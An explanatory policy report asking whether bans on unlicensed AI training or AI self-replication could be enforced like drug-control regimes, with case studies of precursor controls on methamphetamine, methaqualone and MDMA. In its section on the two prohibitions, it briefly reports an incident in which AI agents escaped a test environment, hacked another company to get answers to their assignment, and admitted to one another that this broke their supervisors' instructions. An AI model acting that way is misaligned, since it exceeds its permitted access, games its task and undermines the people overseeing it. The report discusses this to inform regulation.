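# Can bans on AI self-replication or unlicensed training be enforced like controlled substance regimes?

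## How drug control works and what the AI bans would prohibit

Under a controlled substance regime, a government lists a drug, licenses certain people to make and handle it, and punishes anyone else who makes, sells or holds it. Three United Nations conventions, of 1961, 1971 and 1988, set common rules for these regimes, and almost every state has accepted them. Some legislators and researchers want bans on artificial intelligence (AI) that would need similar policing. One would prohibit organisations from training the most powerful AI models without a licence. Another would prohibit autonomous replication, in which an AI system obtains computing resources and runs copies of itself there without human authorisation. Whether governments could enforce either ban with the tools of drug control is an open question, but drug control's long record can help answer it.

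AI regulators would face several of the same problems as drug agencies. Demand for the product is strong. The inputs have large legal uses, so a government cannot simply ban them. Pseudoephedrine goes into cold remedies as well as methamphetamine, and the data centres that train AI models also run climate simulations and molecular modelling. A producer facing strict laws in one country can set up in another. Drug agencies have dealt with these problems for decades, and in a few cases, such as the American restrictions on ephedrine and pseudoephedrine, researchers have measured what happened to the market afterwards.

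### Schedules, licences, quotas and records

According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Controlled Substances Act (CSA)* (2025), the 1970 US statute sorts drugs into five schedules by medical use and potential for abuse. A drug's schedule determines how tightly the law restricts it and how severely courts can punish its misuse. Schedule I drugs have no accepted medical use, and people may lawfully make or possess them only for federally approved research. Fentanyl and cocaine have medical uses and are in Schedule II. The Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA), which administers the system, ordinarily adds a drug only after a scientific evaluation by the Food and Drug Administration. Because this process can take years, Congress created an emergency procedure in 1984. The DEA can now place a drug in Schedule I with 30 days' notice for up to two years, with a possible third. The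 law also covers analogues, which are unlisted substances that closely resemble a Schedule I or II drug in structure or effect, so a seller cannot avoid the law by making a small chemical change alone.

The lists are still growing. In March 2026 the Commission on Narcotic Drugs, the UN body where states vote on international listings, added three more substances, according to the UN Office on Drugs and Crime (UNODC) notice *Three NPS placed under international control at the 69th Session* (2026). Two of them were nitazenes, a family of synthetic opioids.

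Once a drug is on a schedule, almost everyone who handles it except the patient must register with the DEA. Manufacturers and distributors renew their registration each year, while hospitals, pharmacies and doctors renew every one to three years. A firm needs a separate registration for each principal place of business. It must keep its stock locked up, and the most restricted drugs must be in a safe or vault. Inspectors may visit. The DEA calls this a "closed system", in which some registered person should be able to account for every dose until it reaches a patient or someone destroys it.

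The agency also caps production. DEA's *Established Aggregate Production Quotas for Schedule I and II Controlled Substances* (2026) allows American manufacturers to make about 731 kilograms of fentanyl in 2026 and about 50 tonnes of oxycodone for sale, but only 30 grams of each of nine nitazenes that the agency listed on an emergency basis in 2025. The DEA divides these totals among individual firms, and for certain opioids it must estimate how much is diverted from the legal trade and cut the quota to match. The limits also affect legal users. The 2026 quotas drew 5,044 comments, many from pain patients who described going from pharmacy to pharmacy to fill a prescription. The DEA replied that its quotas were sufficient and that no nationwide shortage of oxycodone or hydrocodone was on the official list.

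The DEA uses records to check what registered firms do. Firms take a full inventory every two years and log what they make, receive and sell. A buyer of a Schedule I or II drug must place a written order, with a copy to the DEA, and many transactions also enter a central database, so the agency can have evidence from both the buyer and the seller. Sellers must also report suspicious orders, meaning those of unusual size or frequency or those that depart from a customer's normal pattern.

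### Precursors and export notices

A precursor is a chemical that manufacturers turn into a drug, and many precursors have large legal uses. Article 12 of the 1988 convention (UNODC, 1988) brings these chemicals under international control. The International Narcotics Control Board (INCB), a body of thirteen experts that monitors the drug treaties, first assesses whether illicit makers frequently use the chemical and whether the resulting drug problem warrants international action. It has to weigh the chemical's legal uses and how easily industry or traffickers could switch to a substitute. The Commission can then list the chemical by a two-thirds majority, and the decision takes full effect 180 days after states receive notice.

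The convention lists chemicals in two tables. As of December 2024, Table I had 28 entries, including ephedrine and pseudoephedrine, and Table II had eight, mostly common solvents and acids such as acetone, toluene and sulphuric acid (United Nations, *The International Drug Control Conventions*, 2024). For both tables, states must monitor international trade, require proper labels and shipping papers, keep those papers available for two years, and seize a consignment when there is enough evidence that it is bound for illicit manufacture. Chemical companies must tell the authorities about suspicious orders. The treaty is less strict about domestic production, where states "may" license makers and distributors.

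Table I has grown quickly because traffickers' suppliers change their chemistry. A designer precursor is an unlisted chemical made because it converts easily into a listed precursor or drug. INCB's *Precursor and chemical trends in illicit drug manufacturing* (2025) marks more than half of the chemicals listed since 2014 as designer precursors with no known legitimate use. In 2024 the Commission listed two fentanyl precursors and 16 precursors of amphetamine-type drugs (INCB, 2025), and those 16 were close relatives of two parent compounds. Listing a whole family at once is an attempt to control the next substitute before suppliers switch to it. This places almost no burden on legal industry when the chemicals have no legal use, but acetone could not be treated the same way because it has many legal uses.

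For Table I chemicals, an importing state can also require notice before each shipment leaves. The exporting government must then name the parties, the chemical, the quantity, the expected dispatch date and the point of entry. Governments exchange these notices on PEN Online, an INCB platform that covered more than 34,000 planned shipments in 2025 (Mishra, *UN drug alert stops shipment*, 2026). In March 2025 it helped officials stop three tons of a fentanyl precursor added to Table I only the previous December. According to INCB's *International cooperation through the drug control conventions has helped people* (2026), that amount could have yielded 1.4 to 3.3 tons of fentanyl, roughly two to four and a half times the US legal quota for 2026.

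Notices work only if an official reads them and objects. INCB figures show that recipients view 85 per cent of them. DEA's *ORCHID Notice of Transshipments or Transfers* (2026) requires 15 days' notice of large shipments of listed chemicals through the United States to other countries, but silence from the agency counts as approval.

### Penalties, and what the legal system leaves outside

American drug law has separate penalties for breaking the registration rules and for trafficking. A registered firm that breaks the rules usually faces warnings, fines or the loss of its registration, and a knowing breach can bring up to a year in prison. Anyone who makes or sells drugs outside the system faces trafficking penalties, which for large quantities of drugs such as heroin or methamphetamine are ten years to life in prison and fines of up to $50 million for an organisation. Registration does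 not protect against trafficking charges. The Supreme Court held in 1975 that prosecutors can charge a registered doctor as a trafficker, and in 2022 it added that they must prove the doctor knew or intended that the conduct was unauthorised. After that ruling, the Justice Department dropped its case against a drug distributor, Miami-Luken, and its executives, according to the Congressional Research Service.

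The INCB maintains that very little of the legal drug supply reaches illicit markets, and that for psychotropic medicines the flow has "virtually stopped". But the INCB helps run the system it is assessing, and American opioid prosecutions suggest that the leakage has not been small everywhere. The claim also covers only drugs made by licensed firms. In the same statement, the INCB describes a fast-growing cocaine market and expanding illicit manufacture of synthetic drugs in Europe, neither of which needs a licensed factory. A government can therefore run a tight licensing system and still have a large illegal market beside it, which matters for any plan to license AI developers.

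### The two AI prohibitions

A developer trains an AI model by running an enormous number of calculations over a body of data. This produces a set of numbers called the model's weights, and anyone who has them can copy and run the model. Regulators measure the size of a training run by its compute, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) it uses. A ban on unlicensed training would set a training threshold and require a government's permission for any run above it.

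The European Union's AI Act uses a training-compute threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP. If one Nvidia H100, a chip common in AI data centres, sustains about 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, a training run of that size would occupy 10,000 of them for a month. An organisation has to plan the run, pay for it and find the electricity, so authorities have a company they can license and, if it disobeys, prosecute.

Crossing the European threshold triggers risk assessments, mitigation measures and reports of serious incidents, according to Ansari (2026) in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, but it does not trigger a licence requirement. The United States once required developers to report large runs, under an executive order that a later order revoked in January 2025, and Britain relies on voluntary testing. No general ban on unlicensed training is in force. The best-known American bill would go further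 than licensing. As Sanders and Casar summarise it in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, it would permanently prohibit superintelligence and pause advanced development until a new regulator has written rules. The bill is unlikely to pass Congress, according to Cappelletti (2026) in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*.

Unlike unlicensed training, autonomous replication needs no training run, since the model already exists, and it may need only enough hardware to operate the model. It also poses a problem for the law because there may be no person who decided on it. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) describes an incident that partly illustrates this problem. During a safety exercise, more than a thousand OpenAI agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) escaped their test environment and hacked the company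 Hugging Face to find answers to their assignment. They acknowledged to one another that this violated what their human supervisors had asked. The incident was an intrusion, however, and the account mentions no self-copying.

Drug trafficking law is a poor model for cases where software copies itself against instructions. It requires proof that somebody acted knowingly or intentionally, and it holds a corporation liable based on what its employees knew. In these cases, there may be no employee who knew anything. The registration rules look more promising because a firm that fails to keep proper records can be liable for negligence alone. A replication ban would probably have to work similarly, by placing containment duties on the developer, the operator and the companies that rent out computers. For now, such a ban seems to exist only as a proposal. Ansari's survey of AI policy instruments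 covers compute thresholds, voluntary testing, export rules and treaty plans, but not a ban on self-replication.

### How the parts correspond

| Drug control | Nearest AI counterpart |
|---|---|
| Scheduled drug | Model trained above the threshold |
| Precursor | AI chip |
| Registered manufacturer | Licensed developer |
| Production quota | Cap on training compute |
| Order forms and sales records | Compute reports from developers and cloud providers |
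| Export notice | Chip export licence |

The parallel in the first row is the weakest. A drug is used up when someone takes it, and police who seize a kilogram remove it from the market. A model's weights are a file, so confiscating one copy does nothing about the others. A drug agency that loses one shipment can still stop later ones, but if a thief or careless employee releases a model's weights once, control over that model may be lost. With an open-weight model, one whose weights anyone may download, there is no closed system left to guard.

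Unlike precursors, chips can be reused. Making a drug uses up the precursor, so a trafficker needs a steady supply, and an interruption soon disrupts production. A chip that has trained one model can train the next, and can run copies of either, for years. A government that controls only new sales therefore leaves existing chips in use. This makes chips more like laboratory equipment than chemicals, and the UNODC text is least detailed on equipment. Article 13, which covers it, is a single sentence that lets states take such measures "as they deem appropriate".

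Record-keeping is also weaker for AI. The DEA can compare a buyer's order with a seller's report. According to Ansari, the EU, the United States and Britain have all relied on developers' self-reported compute figures, and none has an independent technical means of checking them. A chemist can also identify cocaine from a sample, but a model's weights don't reliably show how much computation was used to train it.

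AI regulators have one advantage over drug agencies. In *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) contrast advanced chips with data, algorithms and trained models, which people can share easily. Chips are physical goods that a seller can withhold, and large clusters of them use enough power to be noticeable. A handful of companies also dominate several steps in making them, while few drug precursors have so narrow a source. Because this advantage depends on large clusters, it applies mainly to the training ban. Sastry and colleagues recommend leaving small-scale computing outside such controls, and a replicating system may need nothing larger.

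### Chokepoint, diversion, displacement and leakage

A chokepoint is a stage of supply that every producer must go through and few firms or places control. The extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines that print the finest chip patterns are a standard example. Illicit drug laboratories use sulphuric acid, but it is not a chokepoint because so many factories make it that no government could limit traffickers' supply by supervising just one.

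Diversion is the movement of a legally made good into illegal hands. In 2019 American prosecutors charged the Rochester Drug Cooperative, a distributor, over sales of oxycodone and fentanyl to pharmacies that dispensed them illegally. The drugs had been made legally within the closed system. Reselling an AI chip from a licensed buyer to a prohibited one would also be diversion, a problem that officials enforcing American chip export controls already face.

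Enforcement can also cause displacement, a shift of the banned activity to another place, supplier, method or product. CND Blog's *Plenary Wednesday morning session* (2026), an informal record, reports that in March 2026 the American delegation told the Commission on Narcotic Drugs that traffickers were adapting to international listings and that sedatives such as medetomidine and xylazine were appearing in the drug supply. This is one government's interpretation and does not establish that the listings caused the change. AI developers could also move to countries without a licensing law. The drafters of an American bill to halt data-centre construction seem to have considered this. The bill would also restrict exports of advanced chips to countries that lack comparable protections, according to a forum post, *Sen. Sanders (I-VT) and Rep. Ocasio-Cortez (D-NY) propose AI data*.

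Leakage is the share of a banned activity that continues despite enforcement. If developers would have carried out twenty large training runs in a year without a ban, and one goes ahead in secret under it, leakage is 5 per cent. Leakage is hard to measure because nobody can observe how many runs would have happened without the ban, and developers try to hide the ones that go ahead.

### Judging whether a control worked

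Leakage is hard to observe directly, so researchers look for signs of it in the market. They usually start with price, because buyers should pay more if a control makes a drug scarcer and demand holds steady. They also need to measure purity, because dealers often dilute a scarce drug without changing its street price. If a $100 gram falls from 80 per cent purity to 40 per cent, the price per pure gram rises from $125 to $250. Researchers who recorded only the street price would miss the shortage.

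Use and harm matter more to the public, but they are harder to interpret. Synthetic drug overdoses recently fell by 27 per cent in the United States and 17 per cent in Canada, but the INCB says it is too early to tell whether the fall will last. Better treatment or a change in who takes drugs could lower deaths without any change in supply. It is easier to credit a control with an effect if price, purity and harm all change soon after the control begins. Seizures are a poor substitute for these measures. The INCB reports record methamphetamine seizures in East and South-East Asia, where methamphetamine remains the leading synthetic drug threat. Those seizures may mean only that traffickers shipped more.

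Time to recovery is how long the market takes to return to its former price, purity and level of use. In the first few months, a control that causes a six-month shortage can look identical to one that causes a ten-year shortage. Researchers also have to check whether supply moved, since a fall in one country may lead to a rise in a neighboring country or to the sale of a more dangerous drug in the same city.

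Most of these measures have a rough equivalent for AI, though street purity does not. Price corresponds to the premium that a forbidden buyer pays for a smuggled chip. The largest training run that an unlicensed developer can complete shows how much capacity got through, and recovery is the time such a developer needs to reach the scale it would have had without the ban. Movement would mean new computing clusters in countries that issue no licences. Most of the market measures don't apply to autonomous replication, because a system that copies itself need not buy from anyone. An enforcer would have to count incidents and record how long each unauthorised copy ran before someone found it and shut it down.

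## Methamphetamine: controls on ephedrine and pseudoephedrine

Methamphetamine is a synthetic stimulant. For most of the 1990s and 2000s, producers supplying the American market made it from ephedrine or pseudoephedrine, which are also ingredients of cold and sinus remedies. Illicit laboratories cannot easily make either chemical. *Are Supply-Side Drug Control Efforts Effective?* (Dobkin, Nicosia and Weinberg, 2013) explains that manufacturing them is a complex, large-scale industrial process and that production is concentrated. This gave the United States a possible chokepoint, and the government regulated the two chemicals in stages between 1989 and 2006. Researchers have measured how several of those stages affected the drug market.

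### Five federal laws and their exemptions

The Chemical Diversion and Trafficking Act of 1988, which took effect in 1989, required suppliers of bulk ephedrine and pseudoephedrine to keep records, report transactions and give notice of imports and exports. According to the U.S. Department of Justice, no other major chemical-producing country had such mandatory controls. But the law exempted over-the-counter tablets and capsules, and methamphetamine producers turned to those.

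Congress responded with a second law in 1993, which took effect in April 1994. A Federal Register (1994) notice describes its purpose as closing the avenues that illicit producers had used to evade the first. Anyone who made, distributed, imported or exported a listed precursor now needed a DEA registration, which the agency could refuse or revoke. The law restricted ephedrine tablets but exempted most pseudoephedrine products. It did allow the Attorney General to remove the exemption from any medicine that traffickers were diverting, after considering the scope, duration and significance of the diversion. By April 1996, small producers in California were buying cold medicine from drugstores. One state team found bags of it at three of the four laboratories it had raided in two weeks, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Illegal Drug Makers Buying Up Sinus Pills From Stores*.

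A third law, passed later in 1996, controlled pseudoephedrine products but exempted those in blister packs. The DEA (2002) published its final rule on these products more than five years later. In the meantime, traffickers were dealing in tablets on a large scale. In *Operation Mountain Express*, a DEA investigation that culminated in August 2000, agents arrested more than 140 people and seized ten tonnes of pseudoephedrine tablets, enough to make about eight tonnes of methamphetamine. A fourth law, in 2000, lowered the threshold for regulated sales to nine grams but kept the exemption for blister packs.

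Between 2004 and 2006, 35 US states restricted sales of cold medicines containing ephedrine or pseudoephedrine. Most capped the amount a customer could buy and made shops keep the products behind the counter or in a locked cabinet. Many also required identification and a logbook of purchasers. The federal Combat Methamphetamine Epidemic Act of 2005 extended similar rules to the whole country during 2006. It also required quotas on the import and manufacture of the chemicals, and a DEA registration rule needed for those quotas took effect in March 2010.

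Dobkin and colleagues conclude that each federal law before 2005 led producers to switch to whatever source remained unregulated. The exemptions spared millions of people with colds, and the companies that supplied them, from the rules. But they also left some forms of the chemical unregulated, and a producer could use nearly any form.

### The shortage of 1995

The largest measured effect came from action against distributors. In May 1995 the DEA shut down two suppliers that may have been providing more than half of the precursors used to make methamphetamine in the United States. *The War on Drugs* (Dobkin and Nicosia, 2009) treated the sudden loss of supply as a natural experiment. It compared administrative records, largely from California, from before and after the shutdown. The records covered the drug's price and purity, hospital and treatment admissions, drug use among people under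 arrest, and crime.

The price of methamphetamine tripled, and purity fell from 90 per cent to 20 per cent. Amphetamine-related hospital admissions fell by 50 per cent and treatment admissions by 35 per cent. Methamphetamine use among arrestees fell by 55 per cent, and felony methamphetamine arrests fell by half. Changes in treatment or policing are very unlikely to have caused all these changes at once, so the shortage was almost certainly real. But property and violent crime did not fall substantially, so the shortage did little to help people who did not use the drug.

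The price returned to its original level within four months, while purity, arrests, and admissions to hospital and treatment took up to 18 months to come close to their earlier levels. For part of that period, buyers were paying the old price for a diluted drug. The effect was brief but large by the standards of drug enforcement, and Moore and Schnepel (2021) describe the effect on price as one of the larger ones in the research literature.

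Dobkin and Nicosia attribute the success to a highly concentrated market for the inputs. In a passage quoted in Shostack's *It's hard to change a market*, they warn that it may be difficult to repeat with cocaine or heroin, whose sources of supply are less centralised. The concentration did not last. According to an Office of Justice Programs abstract of a DEA paper, traffickers adjusted to the agency's efforts by using substitute precursors and diverting shipments from other distributors at home and abroad. Pseudoephedrine tablets, a replacement for ephedrine, were already on sale and still largely exempt from controls in 1995.

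### How much the regulations themselves achieved

James Cunningham and Lon-Mu Liu gave a more favourable account of the regulations in 2003. They found that methamphetamine-related hospital admissions in three western states fell sharply after federal rules took effect in 1989, 1995 and 1997, but not after a fourth rule. Their later work on arrests helps to explain the difference. According to *The Identification of Precursor Regulation Impact on the Methamphetamine Market* (Petruželka and Barták, 2020), they found that rules on the chemicals used by large producers reduced arrests for a time, while a rule aimed at small producers did not.

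*Does precursor regulation make a difference?* (Reuter and Caulkins, 2003) compared the hospital findings with other records, which should also have shown signs of scarcity if the regulations had made methamphetamine scarcer. The table shows the percentage changes reported in the paper.

| Measure | 1989 rule | 1995 rule | 1997 rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Methamphetamine hospital admissions, three western states (1989: California only) | −35 | −48 to −71 | −38 to −61 |
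| Emergency-department mentions of methamphetamine, national | −40 | −31 | −33 |
| Emergency-department mentions of other drugs, national | −25 | +6 | +4 |
| Medical examiners' mentions of methamphetamine, six cities | +9 | −4 | −23 |
| Medical examiners' mentions of cocaine and heroin, six cities | −26 | 0 | −3 |

The 1989 result is hard to attribute to the precursor rule alone. That August, the Medellín cartel assassinated a leading Colombian presidential candidate, and the Colombian and American governments responded with an offensive against cocaine. Emergency-department mentions of cocaine fell, as expected, but so did mentions of heroin and marijuana, by about a third. Nobody has fully explained why, and whatever caused those declines could also have caused much of the decline in methamphetamine.

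Mentions of other drugs did not fall in 1995, so a cause specific to methamphetamine is more likely. This is consistent with tests of arrestees in San Diego, where the share of men testing positive for methamphetamine fell from 41 per cent in 1994 to 29 per cent in 1996. After the 1997 rule, positive tests declined in only one of the five cities with the highest rates, and the national price rose by barely 10 per cent for a single quarter. There may still have been a local shortage in Los Angeles, where the U.S. Department of Justice reported that average purity fell from 66 per cent in fiscal 1997 to 44 per cent in fiscal 1999, while the wholesale price rose from about $4,000 a pound to between $5,000 and $6,000. The department suggested that producers might have been struggling to obtain pseudoephedrine.

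Price is the only point on which the evidence directly conflicts. Reuter and Caulkins found no increase in the federal price series in 1995, whereas Dobkin and Nicosia, writing six years later, found that the price had tripled. A national quarterly average may have blurred a short spike that was strongest in the West. The collapse in purity and the fall in admissions and arrestee use are hard to explain without a shortage, so Dobkin and Nicosia's account seems more likely.

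It is less clear which government action caused that shortage. The DEA closed the two suppliers in May 1995, and a new federal regulation followed in August. American officials had also persuaded the Swiss, Czech and Indian governments to help keep ephedrine from traffickers. Correctional News' *History Suggests Meth Epidemic is Controllable*, which draws on reporting by the *Oregonian* newspaper, says about 200 tons were blocked abroad in the 18 months ending in 1995. A before-and-after comparison of one episode cannot separate the effects of these actions. The *Oregonian* also reported that crime fell as the price rose, but Dobkin and Nicosia's statistics do not support this for property or violent crime.

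Reuter and Caulkins also asked whether the benefits were worth the cost. Cunningham and Liu estimated how far admissions fell at first, and acknowledged that the effects had almost disappeared within six to 24 months. The total benefit depends on how long the fall lasts as well as its initial size. As a rough illustration, if admissions fall by 50 per cent and the effect fades steadily over 18 months, the control prevents about four and a half months' worth of admissions. Shops, manufacturers and patients continue to bear the costs of the regulation after the effect has faded.

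### Fewer laboratories, the same drug supply

The state retail laws offered a better test than the federal ones because they took effect on different dates in different states. Dobkin, Nicosia and Weinberg examined laboratory seizures, undercover drug purchases, workplace and hospital drug tests, and arrests. They compared changes in states that had a law with changes over the same months in states that did not yet have one. This largely removes national trends from the estimate, since those trends affect both groups.

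The laws cut the number of methamphetamine laboratories in a state by 36 per cent. Most of the laboratories that disappeared were small, and the researchers estimate that domestic production fell by about 25 per cent. Yet they found no increase in purity-adjusted prices, no significant change in positive drug tests and no change in arrests for possession or sale. They infer that users obtained methamphetamine made elsewhere, which is consistent with DEA evidence that imports from Mexico rose at around the same time. The workplace drug-test data end in April 2006, less than a year after the last states acted, but the hospital data run to the end of 2007 and show similar results.

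Small-scale production recovered somewhat after 2007, partly because organised groups bought the medicines in many small lots. Mississippi went further in 2010 and required a prescription for pseudoephedrine, as Oregon had a few years earlier. *Are Prescription-only Precursor Control Laws a Prescription to Lower the Social Costs* (Scott Cunningham, Finlay and Stoecker, 2014) compared Mississippi with a weighted average of other places, mainly Kentucky, Tennessee and the District of Columbia, whose laboratory seizures had followed a similar path beforehand. In the two years after the law, police seized 1,209 small laboratories in Mississippi, 65 per cent fewer than the 3,500 in the comparison group. When the calculation was repeated for every other state except Oregon, none showed as large a fall.

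The law had no detectable effect on the price of methamphetamine. About 80 per cent of the methamphetamine that Americans used came from Mexico, and the small laboratories made at most 200 doses per batch. Closing them still had some value, because they left toxic waste and sometimes injured people. But cleaning up laboratories and treating the injuries they caused cost about $61 million nationwide in 2005, compared with $23 billion for all the harm associated with the drug. Police may have put less effort into finding laboratories after the law passed, in which case the 65 per cent figure is too high.

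Such controls can also change who supplies the drug. The Czech Republic has had an established methamphetamine market since the 1970s, and before 2009 its small "kitchen" producers got pseudoephedrine medicines from local pharmacies. The government then tightened sales in stages. Petruželka and Barták used a statistical method to find when monthly arrests and hospital-treated intoxications shifted to new levels between 2004 and 2016. Arrests of foreign nationals for methamphetamine offences rose to a higher level in mid-2009 and again in early 2013, and organised-crime cases also shifted. Producers began to import medicines from neighbouring countries, and industrial-style laboratories appeared.

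The Czech researchers conclude that regulation favoured organised and foreign groups without reducing arrests or intoxications. The evidence that it did not reduce arrests or intoxications is stronger than the evidence that it favoured those groups. Intoxications changed level only once, when they rose in late 2013. But the police had made drug markets a priority that year, which probably raised arrests and may have affected who was arrested. Laboratories also remained common in the country. European Union members reported 300 in 2017, of which 264 were Czech.

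Research from other countries gives some support to the idea that the market reorganised. A Canadian study reviewed by Petruželka and Barták linked some precursor rules to an increase in methamphetamine-related hospital admissions, which it attributed to a shift from small producers to criminal organisations that were better at evading the rules. In Australia, domestic production fell and supply offences rose after electronic tracking of pharmacy sales began, while possession did not change.

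### Mexico and the change of chemistry

Groups based in Mexico already dominated the American methamphetamine market by the mid-1990s, a decade before retail laws closed small American laboratories, so those laws did not create the Mexican industry. The U.S. Department of Justice attributes the groups' dominance to several factors, including their access to wholesale ephedrine on the international market and their control of established smuggling networks for cocaine, heroin and marijuana. They were also producing high-purity methamphetamine in unprecedented quantities. When the American laboratories closed, these groups were able to replace the lost supply.

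Mexico restricted imports of pseudoephedrine and ephedrine in 2008 and 2009. Small-laboratory activity in the United States then rebounded, according to federal intelligence cited by Cunningham and colleagues, so production seems to have moved in both directions across the border. The large Mexican producers found a more lasting solution by switching to a method that starts from phenyl-2-propanone (P2P) and needs neither ephedrine nor pseudoephedrine. Makers of MDMA later evaded controls in a similar way, by using designer precursors.

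Producers replaced the controlled chemicals without any lasting loss of quality. Methamphetamine molecules come in two mirror-image forms, one much more psychoactive than the other. Caulkins (2025), in *Comment to the United States Sentencing Commission Public Hearing on Methamphetamine*, notes that some production methods used to yield a mixture of the two. Those mixtures have largely disappeared in the United States. DEA samples averaged more than 90 per cent purity from 2011 to 2020, and by the end of that period almost all of the drug was in the potent form.

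Mexican cartels dominate methamphetamine production in North America and are exporting their chemical methods to Europe and Africa, according to a United Nations warning reported in Tribuna's *ONU* (2026). Horrell (2026), in *Mexican Meth Expertise Spreads to African Labs*, also reports that their expertise has spread to African laboratories. Mexico has developed a serious drug problem too. Treatment for methamphetamine disorders there increased 25-fold between 2015 and 2023, according to Mendoza (2026), in *Crecen estragos por las metanfetaminas en México*.

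### The American market today

Methamphetamine in the United States is now cheap and strong. Caulkins analysed prices reported by law enforcement agencies in 2024 and 2025. A gram cost about $46 on average when bought singly, about $11 when bought by the ounce and about $4 when bought by the pound. Cocaine cost about twice as much by the gram and more than seven times as much by the pound. In a federal sample of sentenced offenders, average methamphetamine purity was 91 per cent among street dealers and 95 per cent among high-level suppliers, so sellers hardly dilute the drug as it moves down the chain.

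Police samples may miss dilution at the last step of distribution. A drug-checking service in Los Angeles County tested 68 methamphetamine samples from users in 2023 and 2024 and found an average purity of 58 per cent. At that purity, a $46 gram costs about $79 per pure gram, compared with about $50 at the purity of the police samples. Reuter and Caulkins put the 1989 price at $219 to $250 per pure gram. The comparison is approximate because the sources and sale sizes differ, but the drug now costs well under half as much, even before adjusting for inflation.

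Recent figures on the amount consumed are harder to find. The last national estimate put consumption in 2016 at 171 tonnes of pure methamphetamine, and the number of people using it at least four times a month at 3.2 million. Local reports suggest that supply remains plentiful. *Meth surge hits Palm Beach County as rising cocaine prices push users* (Hussey, 2026) reports that federal agents in the Florida county described an unprecedented surge in 2026, which they linked to rising cocaine prices pushing users towards a cheaper stimulant.

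The American government is still trying to intercept the chemicals. In December 2026 it announced that it had seized more than 400,000 kilograms bound for Mexican cartels (ABC News, *DOJ, DHS seize meth precursor chemicals from cartels worth over $500 million*, 2026). Whether a seizure this large causes a shortage depends on how much else is in transit and how soon the cartels can reorder.

The ephedrine controls worked when methamphetamine producers relied on a few distributors and had no other source ready. In 1995 that situation lasted only months. Stricter control at the factories might have prolonged it, because few factories could make the chemical and the tablets would never have reached thousands of shops. Even so, factory controls would have become much less effective once large producers learned to make an equally potent drug from something else.

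## Methaqualone, MDMA and Australian heroin: lasting and temporary shortages

The American controls on ephedrine grew out of an earlier campaign against methaqualone, a sedative known in America as Quaalude. Gene Haislip, the DEA official who led that campaign, persuaded foreign governments to cut off the supply of methaqualone powder, and by 1984 the drug had almost disappeared from the American market. Haislip and his colleagues expected the same approach to work against methamphetamine. Heroin in Australia in 2001 and MDMA in Europe around 2008 also ran short after governments put pressure on a small number of suppliers. The MDMA shortage lasted two or three years and the heroin shortage somewhat longer, but methaqualone never returned to the United States on its former scale.

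### Methaqualone and the foreign factories

American doctors began prescribing methaqualone in the mid-1960s as a supposedly non-addictive alternative to barbiturates. By the late 1970s many teenagers were taking it with alcohol. According to Frontline's *The Quaalude Lesson*, by 1981 the DEA ranked methaqualone use second only to marijuana and estimated that 80 to 90 per cent of world production went into the illegal trade. Some users bought prescriptions for about $100 from doctors at "stress clinics". Others took pills from illegal American laboratories or counterfeits from South America.

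The size of the counterfeit trade caught Haislip's attention. He told Frontline in 2005 that legal American production was about seven tons a year, and that officers had seized as much in three or four weeks. The counterfeits contained real methaqualone, which Colombia did not produce, so another country had to be supplying the powder. In August 1980 he went to the Colombian port of Barranquilla and asked customs officials for a seizure with its shipping papers. Domino Theory's *Quaaludes, Fentanyl and the Battle for China's Help on Drugs*, which draws on his unpublished memoir, reports that the first seizure they found was four tonnes that a Hamburg broker had bought from a Hungarian state company. The second was more than 750 kilograms of Chinese powder that had come through Hong Kong.

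Hungary was the world's largest producer of methaqualone but did not use the drug itself. Haislip took his evidence to Budapest in January 1981, and within days officials there agreed to end production. He also secured cooperation from West Germany and Austria. China took longer to act. Its output had risen from four tonnes in 1979 to 36 tonnes in 1980, all of it for export, and a long exchange of cables with the American embassy in Beijing achieved nothing. In March 1982 Haislip described China's role, which was then classified, in a memorandum to the DEA's press officer. The memorandum reached the columnist Jack Anderson's office within weeks, and national newspapers and magazines took up the story. On 18 October 1982 China announced restrictions on exports. In 1984 Congress banned the production and sale of the prescription drug, which only one company made in the United States.

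### How much of the decline the campaign caused

The figures for methaqualone use are poor. The DEA estimated that 20 million pills were on the street in 1980 and expected the number to double in a year. At the usual 300 milligrams a tablet, 20 million pills would need six tonnes of powder, but China produced enough powder in 1980 for 120 million pills. Either most of the Chinese powder went elsewhere or the DEA's estimate was much too low. Domino Theory reports that deaths and injuries were in "free fall" by the beginning of 1983, and Frontline reports that the drug had almost vanished by 1984, but neither gives a count. Both rely heavily on Haislip, who had a strong incentive to view the campaign favourably.

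Demand may also have been falling. Doctors had begun to prescribe other sleeping pills because methaqualone had a bad reputation, which would have left fewer prescriptions to divert and given users other sedatives to take. Haislip judged success by deaths and injuries, but either falling demand or a shortage could have reduced those. Police were also pursuing smugglers. In 1981, Operation Grouper targeted 14 organisations that were bringing in marijuana and millions of doses of methaqualone (DEA, 2021).

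The timing suggests that the loss of foreign powder was the main cause. The DEA had expected rapid growth, but harm fell steeply within months of China's announcement. The 1984 ban came too late to start the decline, though it removed the last legal stock that dealers could divert.

Illicit methaqualone survived the campaign in South Africa, where it is known as Mandrax. It remained in wide use there for decades after the American market collapsed, supplied partly by clandestine laboratories. The UN still controls two chemicals because illicit producers use them to make methaqualone. Suppliers could therefore replace the factories, and South Africa had enough customers to make it worthwhile. The Colombian traffickers who supplied the United States "gave it up", as Haislip put it, when they lost their powder. They could still smuggle cocaine and marijuana, which may explain why they did not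 try harder to find another source.

### MDMA and the missing precursor

European producers of MDMA, the drug usually sold as ecstasy, work mainly in the Netherlands and Belgium. In the 2000s they depended on PMK, a precursor that typically came from China through the ports of Rotterdam and Antwerp, and on safrole, a plant oil they can turn into PMK. Both were under international control, and there was almost no legal trade in PMK.

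Around 2008 both chemicals became scarce. *Recent changes in Europe's MDMA/ecstasy market* (Mounteney, Bo and colleagues, 2016) describes how the contents of ecstasy tablets changed. In France, 82 per cent of more than 7,000 tablets that a monitoring programme analysed between 1999 and 2004 contained MDMA. Seizure data suggest that by 2009 most ecstasy tablets in Europe contained none. Dealers had substituted other stimulants, including piperazines, and mephedrone became popular in its own right in several countries. People who bought ecstasy during the shortage were often taking a drug they had not chosen and knew little about.

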